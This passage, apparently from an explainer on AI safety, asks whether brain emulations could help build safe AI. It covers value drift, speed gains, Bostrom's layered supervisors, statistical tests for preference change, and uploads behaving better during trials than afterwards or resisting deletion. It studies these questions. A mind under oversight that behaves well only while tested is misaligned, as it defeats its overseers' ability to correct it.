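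The same contributor considered outcomes worse than extinction slightly more likely with uploads than with designed AI, because human brains already have a capacity for malice. A reader of *A world of competing human emulations* worried that somewhere there is a person who, given the power, would lovingly recreate hell and send people there. An upload of that person would be dangerous even if its preferences never drifted. Upgrades could also gradually make a kind person's upload cruel, rather than only weakening its good preferences.

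Nesov's opponent in the 2010 thread was more willing to tolerate drift because people's values have always changed and few people mind. Nesov answered that people favour whatever preference they have now. A reader of *A world of competing human emulations* estimated that people endorse changes in their own values about 70 per cent because they naturally value what they value now, 20 per cent because they want their lives to make sense in retrospect, and only 10 per cent because their earlier selves would have agreed.

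The historical changes were also limited. A medieval abbot in a modern city would be appalled by its empty churches, but he would understand why a mother was frightened when her child was ill, and he might enjoy the singing in a bar. Many of the values that people would least like to lose have survived every change of religion and government, probably in part because each generation is born with much the same brain. Upgrades would change the brain itself, so people's contentment with a thousand years of cultural change is weak evidence that they would be content with the result of fifteen upgrades.

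## How much uploads can gain without altered minds

An upload could accomplish a great deal without any edits to the connections in its brain. The people running it could speed it up, copy it, put the copies to work in teams, give them better tools and restart them from a saved state. Nesov thought that without a theory of preference, the only alternative to value drift was "(almost) no improvement". The lack of improvement might not matter much if enough human-level thinking could do most of what people want a superintelligence to do.

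### Speed and numbers

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon calculated how much speed alone might help in a race to build AI. She used the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years ahead of its nearest rival. If the leading AI project had the same lead and could run uploads at a thousand times human speed, its four years would become 4,000 years to work on safety. At a hundred times human speed, it would have 400 years.

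The gains uploads can make without altered minds depend on having enough computers. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts a society in which emulations have taken over most jobs. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but no more memory.

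So a project could run fewer uploads at higher speed. Suppose it has enough computing power to run 50,000 uploads at human speed for the four years of its lead. The table shows what else it could do with that computing power.

| Uploads | Speed | Years each one lives through | Total years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Human speed | 4 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 100 times human speed | 400 | 200,000 |
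| 50 | 1,000 times human speed | 4,000 | 200,000 |

Fifty thousand uploads would be good at checking a very large number of computer programs for errors. Fifty fast uploads would be better at a problem where each idea depends on the one before, because nobody can start on the tenth idea until someone has had the ninth. Copies of one person would tend to get stuck on the same problems, so a project would probably want copies of several different people.

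Speed helps only with work that doesn't have to wait for the outside world. If a tenth of a project's time goes on waiting for deliveries, laboratory results or replies from ordinary humans, researchers who think a thousand times faster will finish the project only about ten times sooner:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9.

The four-year lead would then be worth about 40 years of work, or about 360 if waiting took up only 1 per cent of the time. Work on a theory of preference might involve less waiting than most research, because much of it is pure thought and many of the useful experiments would be on uploads, which can run as fast as the researchers.

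Computers would also seem a thousand times slower to such an upload, so a program that runs for an hour would seem to take six weeks. Salamon counted this as an advantage, because the uploads could keep better track of any AI programs they were testing. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that fast uploads would have far more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would give them more reason to work out why a design is safe and less reason to try thousands of designs and see what happens.

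### Restarting from a saved state

People work better at some times than at others, so Shulman suggested saving an upload regularly and starting each new task with a fresh copy from the moment when it was working best. The project deletes each copy when its task is done, and the next one starts just as rested and interested. He thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson calls such copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work in a society of emulations, at a half or a third of the usual cost.

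Running a copy for only an hour limits how far its values can drift, but also how much it can learn. Shulman's answer was to save the upload again once it has learned what the job requires. For example, an upload might study the theory of preference for ten years, and the project could then save it and run a hundred copies for a month each. No copy would have more than a month to drift from the others. But they would all start with whatever values the upload had acquired during the ten years, because the project can't keep what the upload learned while undoing any changes to its values.

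The copies could also restart from the original state and leave notes for one another. In a LessWrong discussion of a similar scheme, a critic asked what would stop one short-lived copy from having a mistaken philosophical epiphany and passing it on to the rest. Comparing several runs would catch a mistake made by chance, but not one the person was prone to make.

Shulman also imagined giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, testing them, and using the best one as the starting point for the next round. This wouldn't involve editing brains, but keeping the highest scorer would carry the same risk of accidentally selecting for ambition or indifference. The copies' values would probably vary less than if engineers had altered their neurons at random.

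### What a population of copies would want

Even if no upload's values drifted, a society of uploads might have different values from humanity as a whole. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people. He thinks these copies would tend to be smart, conscientious, married and religious, and might work twelve hours per subjective day. Each copy could keep the exact values of the person it came from, and everyone else's values would still have much less influence than they do now.

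Hanson acknowledges that these are guesses. A Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as expecting his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent if one doesn't take them for granted.

Shulman thought that competition would favour people who don't mind deletion. Someone who cares mainly about their own survival would try to escape at the end of the hour, while someone who regards the other copies as themselves, or who cares more about a shared cause, would let the project delete them. If wages barely covered the cost of running an upload, superorganisms made up of people willing to be deleted would need only a modest advantage in productivity to outbid everyone else for hardware.

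He expected similar pressure between countries. In his example, either of two powers could destroy the other by attacking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That loss would be a terrible disaster for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace the dead with new copies, so it might be much more willing to attack.

Regular resets would keep a superorganism's values unusually steady. A government could test one saved upload exhaustively and then staff a whole service with copies of it. Shulman pointed out that such copies could serve as reliable inspectors for an arms treaty or as the police force of a permanent tyranny. But competition might undermine this stability by pushing superorganisms, too, into risky alterations. Shulman thought only a global authority could reliably prevent this.

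### More thinking and better thinking

Speed and copying don't make an upload more intelligent than the original. A dog that lived for a thousand years still wouldn't understand mortgages, and an upload that can keep only a few ideas in mind at once would still have that limit after 4,000 years. Nesov's claim was about intelligence in this sense, so the gains from speed and copying don't refute it. He allowed for those gains when he wrote that uploads might help by being faster theorists of Friendly AI.

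But people, unlike dogs, can write things down. A mathematician who can't hold forty equations in mind can give them a single name and build on that, and such shortcuts have taken mathematics far beyond anything its founders could have followed. Fifty researchers with 4,000 years would presumably get much further. Nobody knows how much further, because some ideas may not break down into steps small enough for a human mind.

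Better tools would help uploads, but some might have goals of their own. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, suggests that an emulation could safely write software tools that work for reasons it understands. A proof checker would qualify, but a huge neural network wouldn't. An upload that relied on such a network for its hardest decisions would have to find out what goals the network had, which is the problem people hoped uploads would avoid.

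The author doubts that safe tools would be enough. Human brains are probably inefficient compared with AI systems built only for performance, so emulations would tend to fall behind. If governments paused the more dangerous research, emulations could work on this problem at perhaps a hundred times normal speed. Without a pause, they would have to learn how to improve themselves while competing, which the author expects to be very hard.

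The essay also proposes a way to make an emulation without scanning a dead brain. Engineers would first train a program to predict a living person's actions from detailed recordings of their brain. They would then use older and older recordings, so that the program had to model how the person reaches a decision and couldn't just detect one already made. This method also fills gaps with whatever works, so the program might predict the person very well in familiar situations but behave quite differently in new ones. The author agrees that getting it to generalise correctly is the main difficulty.

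Whether unaltered uploads would achieve "almost no improvement" depends on the task. A vast amount of human-level thinking might be nearly as good as superintelligence for finding errors in software, but it might be useless for defeating a hostile superintelligence. The most important task is finding a theory of preference. If clever people could do this given enough time, uploads could do it before upgrading themselves. Nesov's argument would then be a reason to delay upgrades rather than give up on them.

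Philosophers have thought about what people really want for over two thousand years without producing a theory that an engineer could use, which suggests that finding one is hard. But few of them were looking for such a theory, and none could inspect a mind in software.

### Four thousand years of reflection

A person who worked on one problem for 4,000 years might change greatly. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that within a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger ones. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he estimated that an em's useful career would last perhaps a century. On that estimate, Salamon's 4,000 years would take forty successive careers. If each new researcher spent twenty years learning what the earlier ones had found, 3,200 years would be left for new work,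 and fewer if the amount to learn kept growing.

Uploads would also need company. Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* predicts that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. To an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a friend's reply that took a day would seem to take nearly three years, so it would have to live among other fast uploads. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members would mostly socialise with one another.

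A commenter on the 2025 essay thought that a fast copy would quickly diverge from its original, partly because it would grow bored with conversations. The author replied that adults' values are fairly stable. However, the evidence for this comes from adult lives of sixty or seventy years, so we can infer little from it about lives of several centuries.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would decide after thinking for a very long time. His thought experiment places a mathematical model of the person's brain in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power, where the person has as much time as they want.

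The AI would only need to reason about how the simulation would turn out, not run it. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining n as the number of primes less than 2^(2^100). The definition picks out exactly one number, and mathematicians can estimate it without counting the primes.

As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution. It is also a useful test of what unaltered uploads could do. The imaginary person has no rivals, no deadline and no shortage of hardware, so if the outcome is bad, the cause must be the person, the environment or the way they reflect.

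In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one reader compared the proposal to kidnapping someone and keeping them in a box until they answered a moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating an extremely pleasant place to live and a community to work with, perhaps made up of copies of themselves. He admitted that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, they would soon realise that their situation was hypothetical, which might change how much they think hypothetical people matter.

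The pleasant environment didn't reassure the reader, who worried that someone might create an attractive companion and put off the moral question forever. Small early choices about the environment could also have large effects later. Another critic thought the plan was far too hard for one person, because the first person would have to create everyone else, organise them into a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own.

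The result might also depend on whose brain the model copied, at what age, in what surroundings, and how long it ran. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that these choices are ethical, even though they look technical. People have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has strong intuitions about whether a simulated philosopher should stop after three centuries or thirty. A project with real uploads would face the same choices, although its members could at least watch the uploads and revise their choices.

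### Whether uploads should come first

Around 2010, many people who worried about AI hoped uploads would arrive first. Salamon mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of more general AI safer. One reason was that people already know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose the first uploads carefully and design institutions for them in advance. In the 2010 thread, a commenter reported that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, agreed it would probably be better for uploads to come first, though further analysis might change their minds.

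The commenter was much less sure that anyone should try to speed up emulation. Research on scanning and neuroscience might produce powerful AI well before it produced an upload. Work on the theory of safe AI might be harder to speed up than work on institutions for managing uploads, so it might need to start earlier. If either AI or emulation was easier to foresee, other people would prepare for it anyway, so the few who planned far ahead might do more good by working on the other.

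Even if uploads came first, they might not stay ahead of AI for long. Salamon argued that if human researchers can design advanced AI, uploaded ones can do it faster, so a world of uploads would lead either to AI or to a lasting halt in research. Hanson told MIT IDE that the age of ems might last only a year or two, which an em running at the typical speed would experience as one or two thousand years.

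Nesov had warned that the same speed would help people building dangerous systems, especially if uploads became faster but no wiser. Shulman replied that emulations could also let a single united group control the pace of AI development everywhere. That group could then spend billions of subjective years designing a safe AI. (A million copies running at a thousand times human speed would together do a billion years of thinking in one year.) Nesov agreed that this could work if the group banned other uses of the technology, but thought such a ban might be impossible once the technology had spread.

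How much uploads can gain also depends on when emulation arrives. If it arrives late, when powerful computers are plentiful, the first group could run its uploads extremely fast and might need only a short lead, but anyone who obtained the software could do the same. If it arrives early, a single upload might need a very expensive machine, and another participant in the thread thought governments would then have years to bring the technology under control. But the first group would have few uploads, probably slow ones, and couldn't fit 4,000 subjective years of work into four calendar years.

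Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) addresses a similar worry, that making humans more intelligent might mean more people building dangerous AI. He asks whether making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger. If it wouldn't, and if people are unlikely to have exactly the safest level of intelligence now, then making them more intelligent would probably help. He also argues that doing great good takes more understanding than doing great harm. People trying to build a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, while people trying to make one safe may get only one chance, so they have to think it through beforehand.

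If Benson-Tilsen is right about this, speed might help careful uploads more than reckless ones, because it gives uploads much more time to think but no more computing power for experiments. However, he admits that many clever people currently work on making AI more powerful. He also expects the benefits to be greatest if intelligence amplification is widely available, so that the majority can restrain a reckless few. The plan Nesov and Shulman discussed would instead require one group to keep everyone else from using uploads as they like.

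The 2026 essay arguing that emulation research is net harmful is about the risks before anyone has an upload. Its author thinks a finished upload would probably be worth the risk. But researchers would first have to make partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how cortical neurons learn. AI companies could use these to build more powerful systems without copying the parts of the brain that make people care about one another. The author guesses that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, and that a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

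Researchers could try to avoid this by copying the brain's fast electrical signals but not the slower processes behind learning. But the emulation would be accurate for at most a minute and couldn't form lasting memories, and the author thinks it would be about as useful as a modern language model. One large, secret project might also avoid it by getting all the way to an upload without leaks, but the author considers this implausible. Partial results are already in demand. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist says the aim of collecting data is to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The author allows that some research may be safer, such as mapping the brain's wiring without working out how it learns.

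Salamon had seen the same difficulty. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also help people build brain-like AI. In her talk, she was least certain about whether anyone could make uploads come first.

It now looks much less likely that they will. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. AI has advanced far faster than that, while a human upload is probably still decades away. The 2025 essay welcomes the idea of a pause in AI development but doubts that a very long one is possible, because governments would have to control more and more computers as computing became cheaper. Without a pause, more capable AI systems would probably have been running for years by the time the first uploads arrived. The uploads might still have thousands of years to think, but by then it could be too late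 to use what they learned.

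## Whether tests and institutions can replace a theory

A project that can't wait for a theory of preference could still upgrade an upload and try to catch anything that goes wrong. Doctors prescribed drugs for centuries without knowing how they worked, and watched what happened. Engineers would have an advantage over those doctors because they could keep an unmodified copy of the upload.

### Copy, compare and undo

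In the basic procedure, the engineers save the upload, make a copy and upgrade only the copy. They then give the original and the copy the same questions and tasks. If the copy's preferences seem to have changed for the worse, they go back to the original and try a different upgrade. Otherwise they keep the upgraded copy and repeat the procedure with it.

Salamon pointed out that engineers could test the same person repeatedly from the same saved moment. For example, they could see whether an upload forgives a friend who forgot its birthday, then rerun the evening with a friend who lied to it. Shulman suggested combining staged situations with psychological tests and direct observation of the upload's software. He expected most alterations to leave an upload impaired or mentally ill. These failures would be easy to spot, but a slight loss of kindness in a much more intelligent copy would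 be much harder to notice.

The older version could do some of the judging. In a comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026), a LessWrong essay about making people more intelligent with brain implants, a reader recommended keeping a previous version of the person to study the new one, with the power to roll back the change. Each upgrade would add or replace a small part, and the new version would try to stay honest with the old one about what it was like.

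The same reader thought that some version of the person must be able to revise this procedure, or it would eventually become an empty formality. Revision is hard to make safe. If upgraded versions can revise the procedure, it is only as reliable as their values, which it is supposed to protect. Allowing only the original to revise it avoids that problem, but the original will eventually be making rules for a mind whose reasons it can't follow.

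### Adjusting motives directly

In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes two ways of keeping an upload's motives good while making it more intelligent. One is to adjust its motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, which he calls emulation modulation. If an upgrade made an upload colder, engineers might imitate MDMA, which may temporarily increase empathy, or oxytocin, which may temporarily increase trust. Bostrom notes that their effects vary and depend on the situation. But he thinks uploads would make it much easier to develop more precise treatments, because engineers could run controlled experiments and reach every part of the brain directly.

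Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, objected that this method is far too coarse. Bostrom's other proposals, which are for AI systems built from scratch, are meant to avoid even subtle errors in a machine's goals. Grace questioned whether any virtual drug would change a mind from wanting a flawed version of human happiness to wanting what people would choose on reflection. She argued that anyone who could make such a drug would probably understand values well enough to have nearly solved the whole problem.

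Suppose an upgrade has made a father care more about his daughter's exam results than about whether she is happy. Digital oxytocin might make him warmer towards her, but it might also make him warmer towards neighbours and strangers. To restore his earlier concern for her, the engineers would need to know what it was and how the upgrade had changed it. They could go back to the copy from before the upgrade, but then they would lose the gain in intelligence.

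Another participant in the reading group worried that brains would tolerate digital changes badly. Brains are known for being robust, but evolution prepared them only for disturbances that animals meet, such as ageing, internal bleeding and hunting in unfamiliar places. A digital change could make every connection of one chemical type 3 per cent stronger, which probably happened to few of our ancestors. The LessWrong contributor who proposed spacing out upgrades was more hopeful, noting that people can still function after surgeons remove half of the brain. This shows that a brain can keep working after an enormous change, but it is weaker evidence that the person keeps wanting the same things.

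Research on motives would also mean experimenting on human minds. Bostrom thinks ethical limits on such experiments could slow the work on motives in particular, so that uploads became dangerously intelligent before anyone knew how to test or correct their goals. The limits could also let less scrupulous teams take the lead. But without any limits, the project might do terrible things to a great many copies of its volunteers.

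### Letting unaltered uploads judge altered ones

Bostrom calls his other method institution design. A project starts with a group of well-motivated uploads and first gives each new upgrade to only a few of them. A panel of uploads without the upgrade then studies the results, and the rest of the group receives the upgrade only if the panel is satisfied. If the upgrade has corrupted the few who received it, they get no more upgrades and no part in important decisions, at least until the group is capable enough to readmit them safely.

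For example, twenty out of a thousand uploads might receive an upgrade and spend a year working alongside the other 980. If the twenty turned out to be corrupt, they would still be a small minority, and only slightly more capable than the 980 judging them, who would have known many of them for years. Because the judges hadn't changed, they could also catch errors that the upgraded uploads no longer regarded as errors, a possibility that Nesov's argument about drift didn't allow for.

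After the whole group has received an upgrade, however, the next panel will consist of upgraded uploads. If the upgrade made everyone slightly less patient with slow people, the new panel will treat that level of patience as normal. Bostrom proposes keeping some of the original uploads unmodified so they can review the others through many upgrades and reverse earlier decisions. He also wants testing to continue after each trial period, since an upload might behave better during a trial than afterwards.

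The tests may stop working as the uploads become more intelligent. Researchers can check a test of honesty by giving it to people whose honesty they already know, but they would then have to use it on a mind more intelligent than any they had checked it on. Smaller upgrades and longer trials would help, but Bostrom accepts that a subtle flaw might not show until the uploads were superintelligent.

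By then, the unmodified originals would be overseeing minds far beyond their own. Bostrom suggests putting layers of supervisors in between, each slightly less capable than the layer it watches, with humans in overall charge. If each layer has half as many members as the one below, the supervisors need never outnumber the workers:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

For example, 1,024 working uploads would need 512 supervisors in the first layer, 256 in the second, and so on up to one at the top, for a total of 1,023. Supervision would roughly double the cost of running the project. Bostrom thinks a project without close rivals could afford this, but a project in a race might not.

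Bostrom compares the human at the top to a demented king whose incompetent court oversees a mediocre administration, which governs a capable people. In ordinary societies, this arrangement would probably collapse if the king tried to take away most of his subjects' abilities. It might last longer in software, because supervisors could observe everything their subordinates did and pause them or return them to an earlier state. But the supervisors might become corrupt, and Bostrom warns that adding parts to a system also adds ways for it to fail. He thinks the method deserves more study but doesn't say that it would work.

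He also admits that the result sounds like a horrible labour camp. To improve conditions, the project could use only volunteers, let them withdraw at any time, give them comfortable surroundings and plenty of rest, and store any upload it stopped so that the upload could live again in better conditions. However, an upload's consent means little if the project can adjust the upload's motives until it agrees, so the project couldn't rely on consent while freely using the digital drugs.

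### How small a change the tests could detect

These methods all depend on noticing when a preference has changed. Suppose testers ask copies of an upload how many hours of a free week they would spend with their family. The answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 hours because each copy has had a different morning. An upgrade then lowers the average answer by 15 minutes, or 0.05 standard deviations.

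The testers compare a group of unaltered copies with a group of upgraded ones, using two common conventions. A significance level of 5 per cent means that if nothing has changed, the test will still raise an alarm 5 per cent of the time. A power of 80 per cent means that if there is a shift of the size they are looking for, they will detect it 80 per cent of the time. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for the number of copies needed in each group:

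n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the shift in standard deviations, and z₁ and z₂ are values from the normal distribution that depend on the significance level and the power. According to *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, they are 1.960 and 0.842 in this case, so

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300.

If every upgrade causes the same shift in the same direction, the change becomes much easier to detect when there are more upgrades between the two versions:

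| Upgrades between the two versions | Time lost with family each week | Shift in standard deviations | Copies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 0.2 | 393 |
| 10 | 2.5 hours | 0.5 | 63 |
| 20 | 5 hours | 1 | 16 |

Suppose a project tests 100 copies of each version and compares each new version with the one before. Each test has only about a 6 per cent chance of raising an alarm, barely more than if the upgrade had changed nothing. Over twenty upgrades, the chance of at least one alarm is about 74 per cent, but it would be 64 per cent even if the upload's preferences had never changed. The project would learn almost nothing from its alarms, though by the twentieth version the upload would be spending 5 fewer hours a week with its family. If the project compared that version with the original instead, 16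 copies of each would probably be enough to reveal the loss.

Medical researchers face the same danger, which they call bio-creep. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues explain in *A victim of its own progress* (2026) how it can happen with migraine drugs. If one trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B, drug C could be considerably worse than drug A without any trial showing it. They propose using the trials that compared the older drug with a placebo to decide how much worse a new drug may be. For uploads, the equivalent would be to keep the original and include it in every comparison.

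Comparing a version with the original works less well if the shifts are random. Twenty random shifts of 0.05 standard deviations would typically add up to about 0.22, and the testers would need about 314 copies in each group to detect a change of that size. That is still far fewer than they would need to compare one version with the next.

Uploads would also make better experimental subjects than people. Testers could give an original copy and an upgraded copy exactly the same morning before asking both the question, so that most ordinary variation affected both answers equally. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 1 hour, a 15-minute shift would be a quarter of a standard deviation, and the formula Naqvi and colleagues give for paired comparisons would require fewer than 130 pairs. This would work best for small upgrades, because a heavily altered copy might react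 so differently to the same morning that pairing the answers no longer helped.

But the testers would have many preferences to check. If they tested a thousand of them at the 5 per cent level, they would expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed. They could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, as Naqvi and colleagues recommend when researchers make many comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent this way, they would need about 19,000 copies in each group to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, but only 48 to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

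A test may also find no change because it can't detect one. Lev and colleagues describe this problem in drug trials, where two treatments can look equally good because the trial couldn't have detected a difference. They suggest trials with three groups, one of which receives a placebo for a limited time. Upload testers could include some copies whose affection for their family they had deliberately weakened by a known amount. If the test failed to identify those copies, finding no change in the upgraded copies wouldn't show that their affection was intact. But it would be hard to justify making someone love their family less in order to check a test.

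### What the tests leave out

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only expressed preference. An upgraded upload might spend less time with its family because it loved them less, or because it had noticed that its teenage son wanted time to himself. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the testers couldn't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right, so they would have to rely on their own sense of what counts as a good reason.

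Testers could also check only for changes they had thought of, and they might not think of a sudden love of Johnny Cash. An upload might give all the right answers about its family, its honesty and its politics but no longer feel sad when a tune ended. Some changes take months to appear, while most of the copies might run for only an hour.

The hardest cases would be those the testers couldn't imagine or judge. Suppose an upgraded upload can choose between ten ways of merging a million minds. The testers could ask the original what it would choose, but the original might not understand the options. If they asked about simpler cases instead, they would learn what the upload wanted in situations an ordinary person could grasp, but people want a superintelligence mainly for decisions that ordinary people can't make.

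### Whether introspection keeps values steady

An upload might notice changes in itself that no outsider would think to test for. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can control where their own values drift much better than companies can control the values of future AI systems, because people have access to their own minds. It also predicts that values will become steadier as introspection improves, and that introspection will improve with intelligence and knowledge of neuroscience. If so, upgrades could make a person better at protecting their values.

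In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on how well people know what they want. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When participants chose between films, it was 0.57.

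Participants drew on more than their own choices when they estimated their weights. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and could earn money by estimating the weights accurately, but their correlations were lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants knew less about how they had combined the features into a decision. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

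Testers should ask an upload what matters to it as well as watch what it does, and they could do this with both the original and the upgraded version. If the upgraded version's account of its preferences no longer matched its choices, something would have gone wrong with its preferences or with its insight into them.

But the study gives little support to the idea that more intelligent people know themselves better. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and neither reasoning ability nor people's ratings of their own insight reliably predicted it. A much larger increase in intelligence might still improve self-knowledge, but until someone has shown that it does, a clever upload's confidence that it knows itself deserves little weight.

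Knowing about a change also doesn't reverse it. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* gives the example of people with depression, who may want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy and not know how. It argues that someone who could modify their own brain could probably fix this. But the same person could also remove the wish to enjoy those things, which might be easier. The essay describes a patient who found that an electrode in her brain produced erotic pleasure. She knew what she was doing, but she kept pressing the button until she neglected everything else.

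The author worries less about changes that make a mind generally less capable, since a person incapacitated by addiction is unlikely to take over the world. A loss of sympathy for outsiders is more dangerous because it would leave a person's other abilities intact. The author thinks better self-understanding could help with this too, but admits having no tools for dangers that are harder to foresee.

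### Whether a diverse group can correct its members

In the 2010 discussion, inklesspen and Nesov's opponent both trusted a large group to deal with members who went wrong. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* also recommends upgrading several people together, because someone who became superintelligent alone might develop odd ideas or suffer from isolation.

As with voting among copies, a group can correct its members only if they go wrong in different ways. If the same upgrade made nearly all of them less interested in music, the group might see a member who still practised the cello as eccentric and help her lose interest too. To prevent this, members would have to receive different upgrades or receive them at different times, as in Bostrom's proposal.

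The members also need similar abilities. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, points out that humans have human values but don't generally put other people's interests ahead of their own, which is why societies need locks and police. These work because no one is enormously more capable than everyone else. He doubts that people could share a society peacefully if some were more than two or three times as intelligent as others, unless a still more intelligent AI enforced the law. A thousand uploads could restrain a member who had become slightly cleverer, but perhaps not one who had gone through ten more upgrades.

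Even identical copies may have different goals. Bostrom notes that if Bob is selfish, he cares about himself while his copy cares about itself. Members of a panel made up of copies of one ambitious person might be very good at spotting ambition in each other and have selfish reasons to look for it, but each might also want to be the first to receive the next upgrade.

### Restraint among everyone who can upgrade

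Long trials and strict panels would slow a careful project, and competition could push its rivals into risky alterations, as Shulman warned. So everyone able to upgrade uploads would have to show restraint. If twenty groups decided independently, and each had a 95 per cent chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all twenty would do so would be about 36 per cent.

Dearnaley expects an unrestricted race to leave whoever upgrades fastest in control, which would be bad for nearly everyone else, including most uploads. Even a kind person who had upgraded a great deal would be at the mercy of a tyrant who had upgraded more. Dearnaley would therefore either ban most enhancements or allow them only under conditions such as a loss of mental privacy or close supervision by a reliable AI. He thinks only aligned AI could make uploading safe, whereas people first hoped that uploading would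 make AI safe.

Shulman's treaty inspectors could enforce an agreement without such an AI. Each side would supply copies of uploads it trusted, and these would form joint teams that could inspect everyone's territory. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, so neither side would have to fear that the other was using inspections to spy on it. Inspections would make a ban on risky upgrades easier to trust, but the two sides would still have to agree on which upgrades were risky. If they couldn't tell, they might have to ban all upgrades above some size, and whichever side was behind would have the least reason to sign.

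### What would be good enough

No upgrade is likely to leave every preference unchanged, so a project would have to decide how much change to accept. Drug regulators face the same question when they decide how much less effective a new drug may be than an old one. Lev and colleagues report that migraine researchers haven't agreed on this limit. A limit that is too loose gives patients worse drugs, and one that is too strict requires trials too large to run.

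Naqvi and colleagues mention a general finding that people tend to notice a change of about half a standard deviation in measures of how they feel. For the upload's family, that would be 2.5 hours a week. A project might accept smaller losses in most things the upload cared about, but no measurable increase in its enjoyment of cruelty. But if human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thought, even unnoticeable losses could add up to a disaster.

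*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* sets a much lower standard. It counts a person's values as stable enough if, once superintelligent, the person would use their power to protect a long period in which humanity could work out what it wants, while interfering as little as possible with human culture. Such a person could lose their sense of humour and most of their friends and still meet this standard. The reader who recommended leaving an earlier version behind thought that success would probably depend on the person keeping a promise, and suggested choosing people who had made great sacrifices to keep promises when they expected no reward. The author agreed that this mattered but had no principled way to find such people.

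Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future minds will share their values. He argues that someone choosing a country to retire to looks for low prices and safety from theft, and cares little about what the locals believe. Likewise, if uploads or robots obey a law that protects everyone's property, humans could live comfortably among them however strange they become. But a superintelligence might be able to change or ignore the law, and people would then depend on its values.

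The decision about what to accept would also depend on who made it. An original that only wanted to be a better mathematician could set its own limits before the upgrades began, perhaps after talking to its family. If the upload would govern other people, they would also have a claim to be heard. To stop uploads from winning elections by copying themselves, Dearnaley proposes that all copies of one person share a single vote. The voters might insist that the upload stay honest and fair but be willing to let it stop loving its children, a change the original might never accept.
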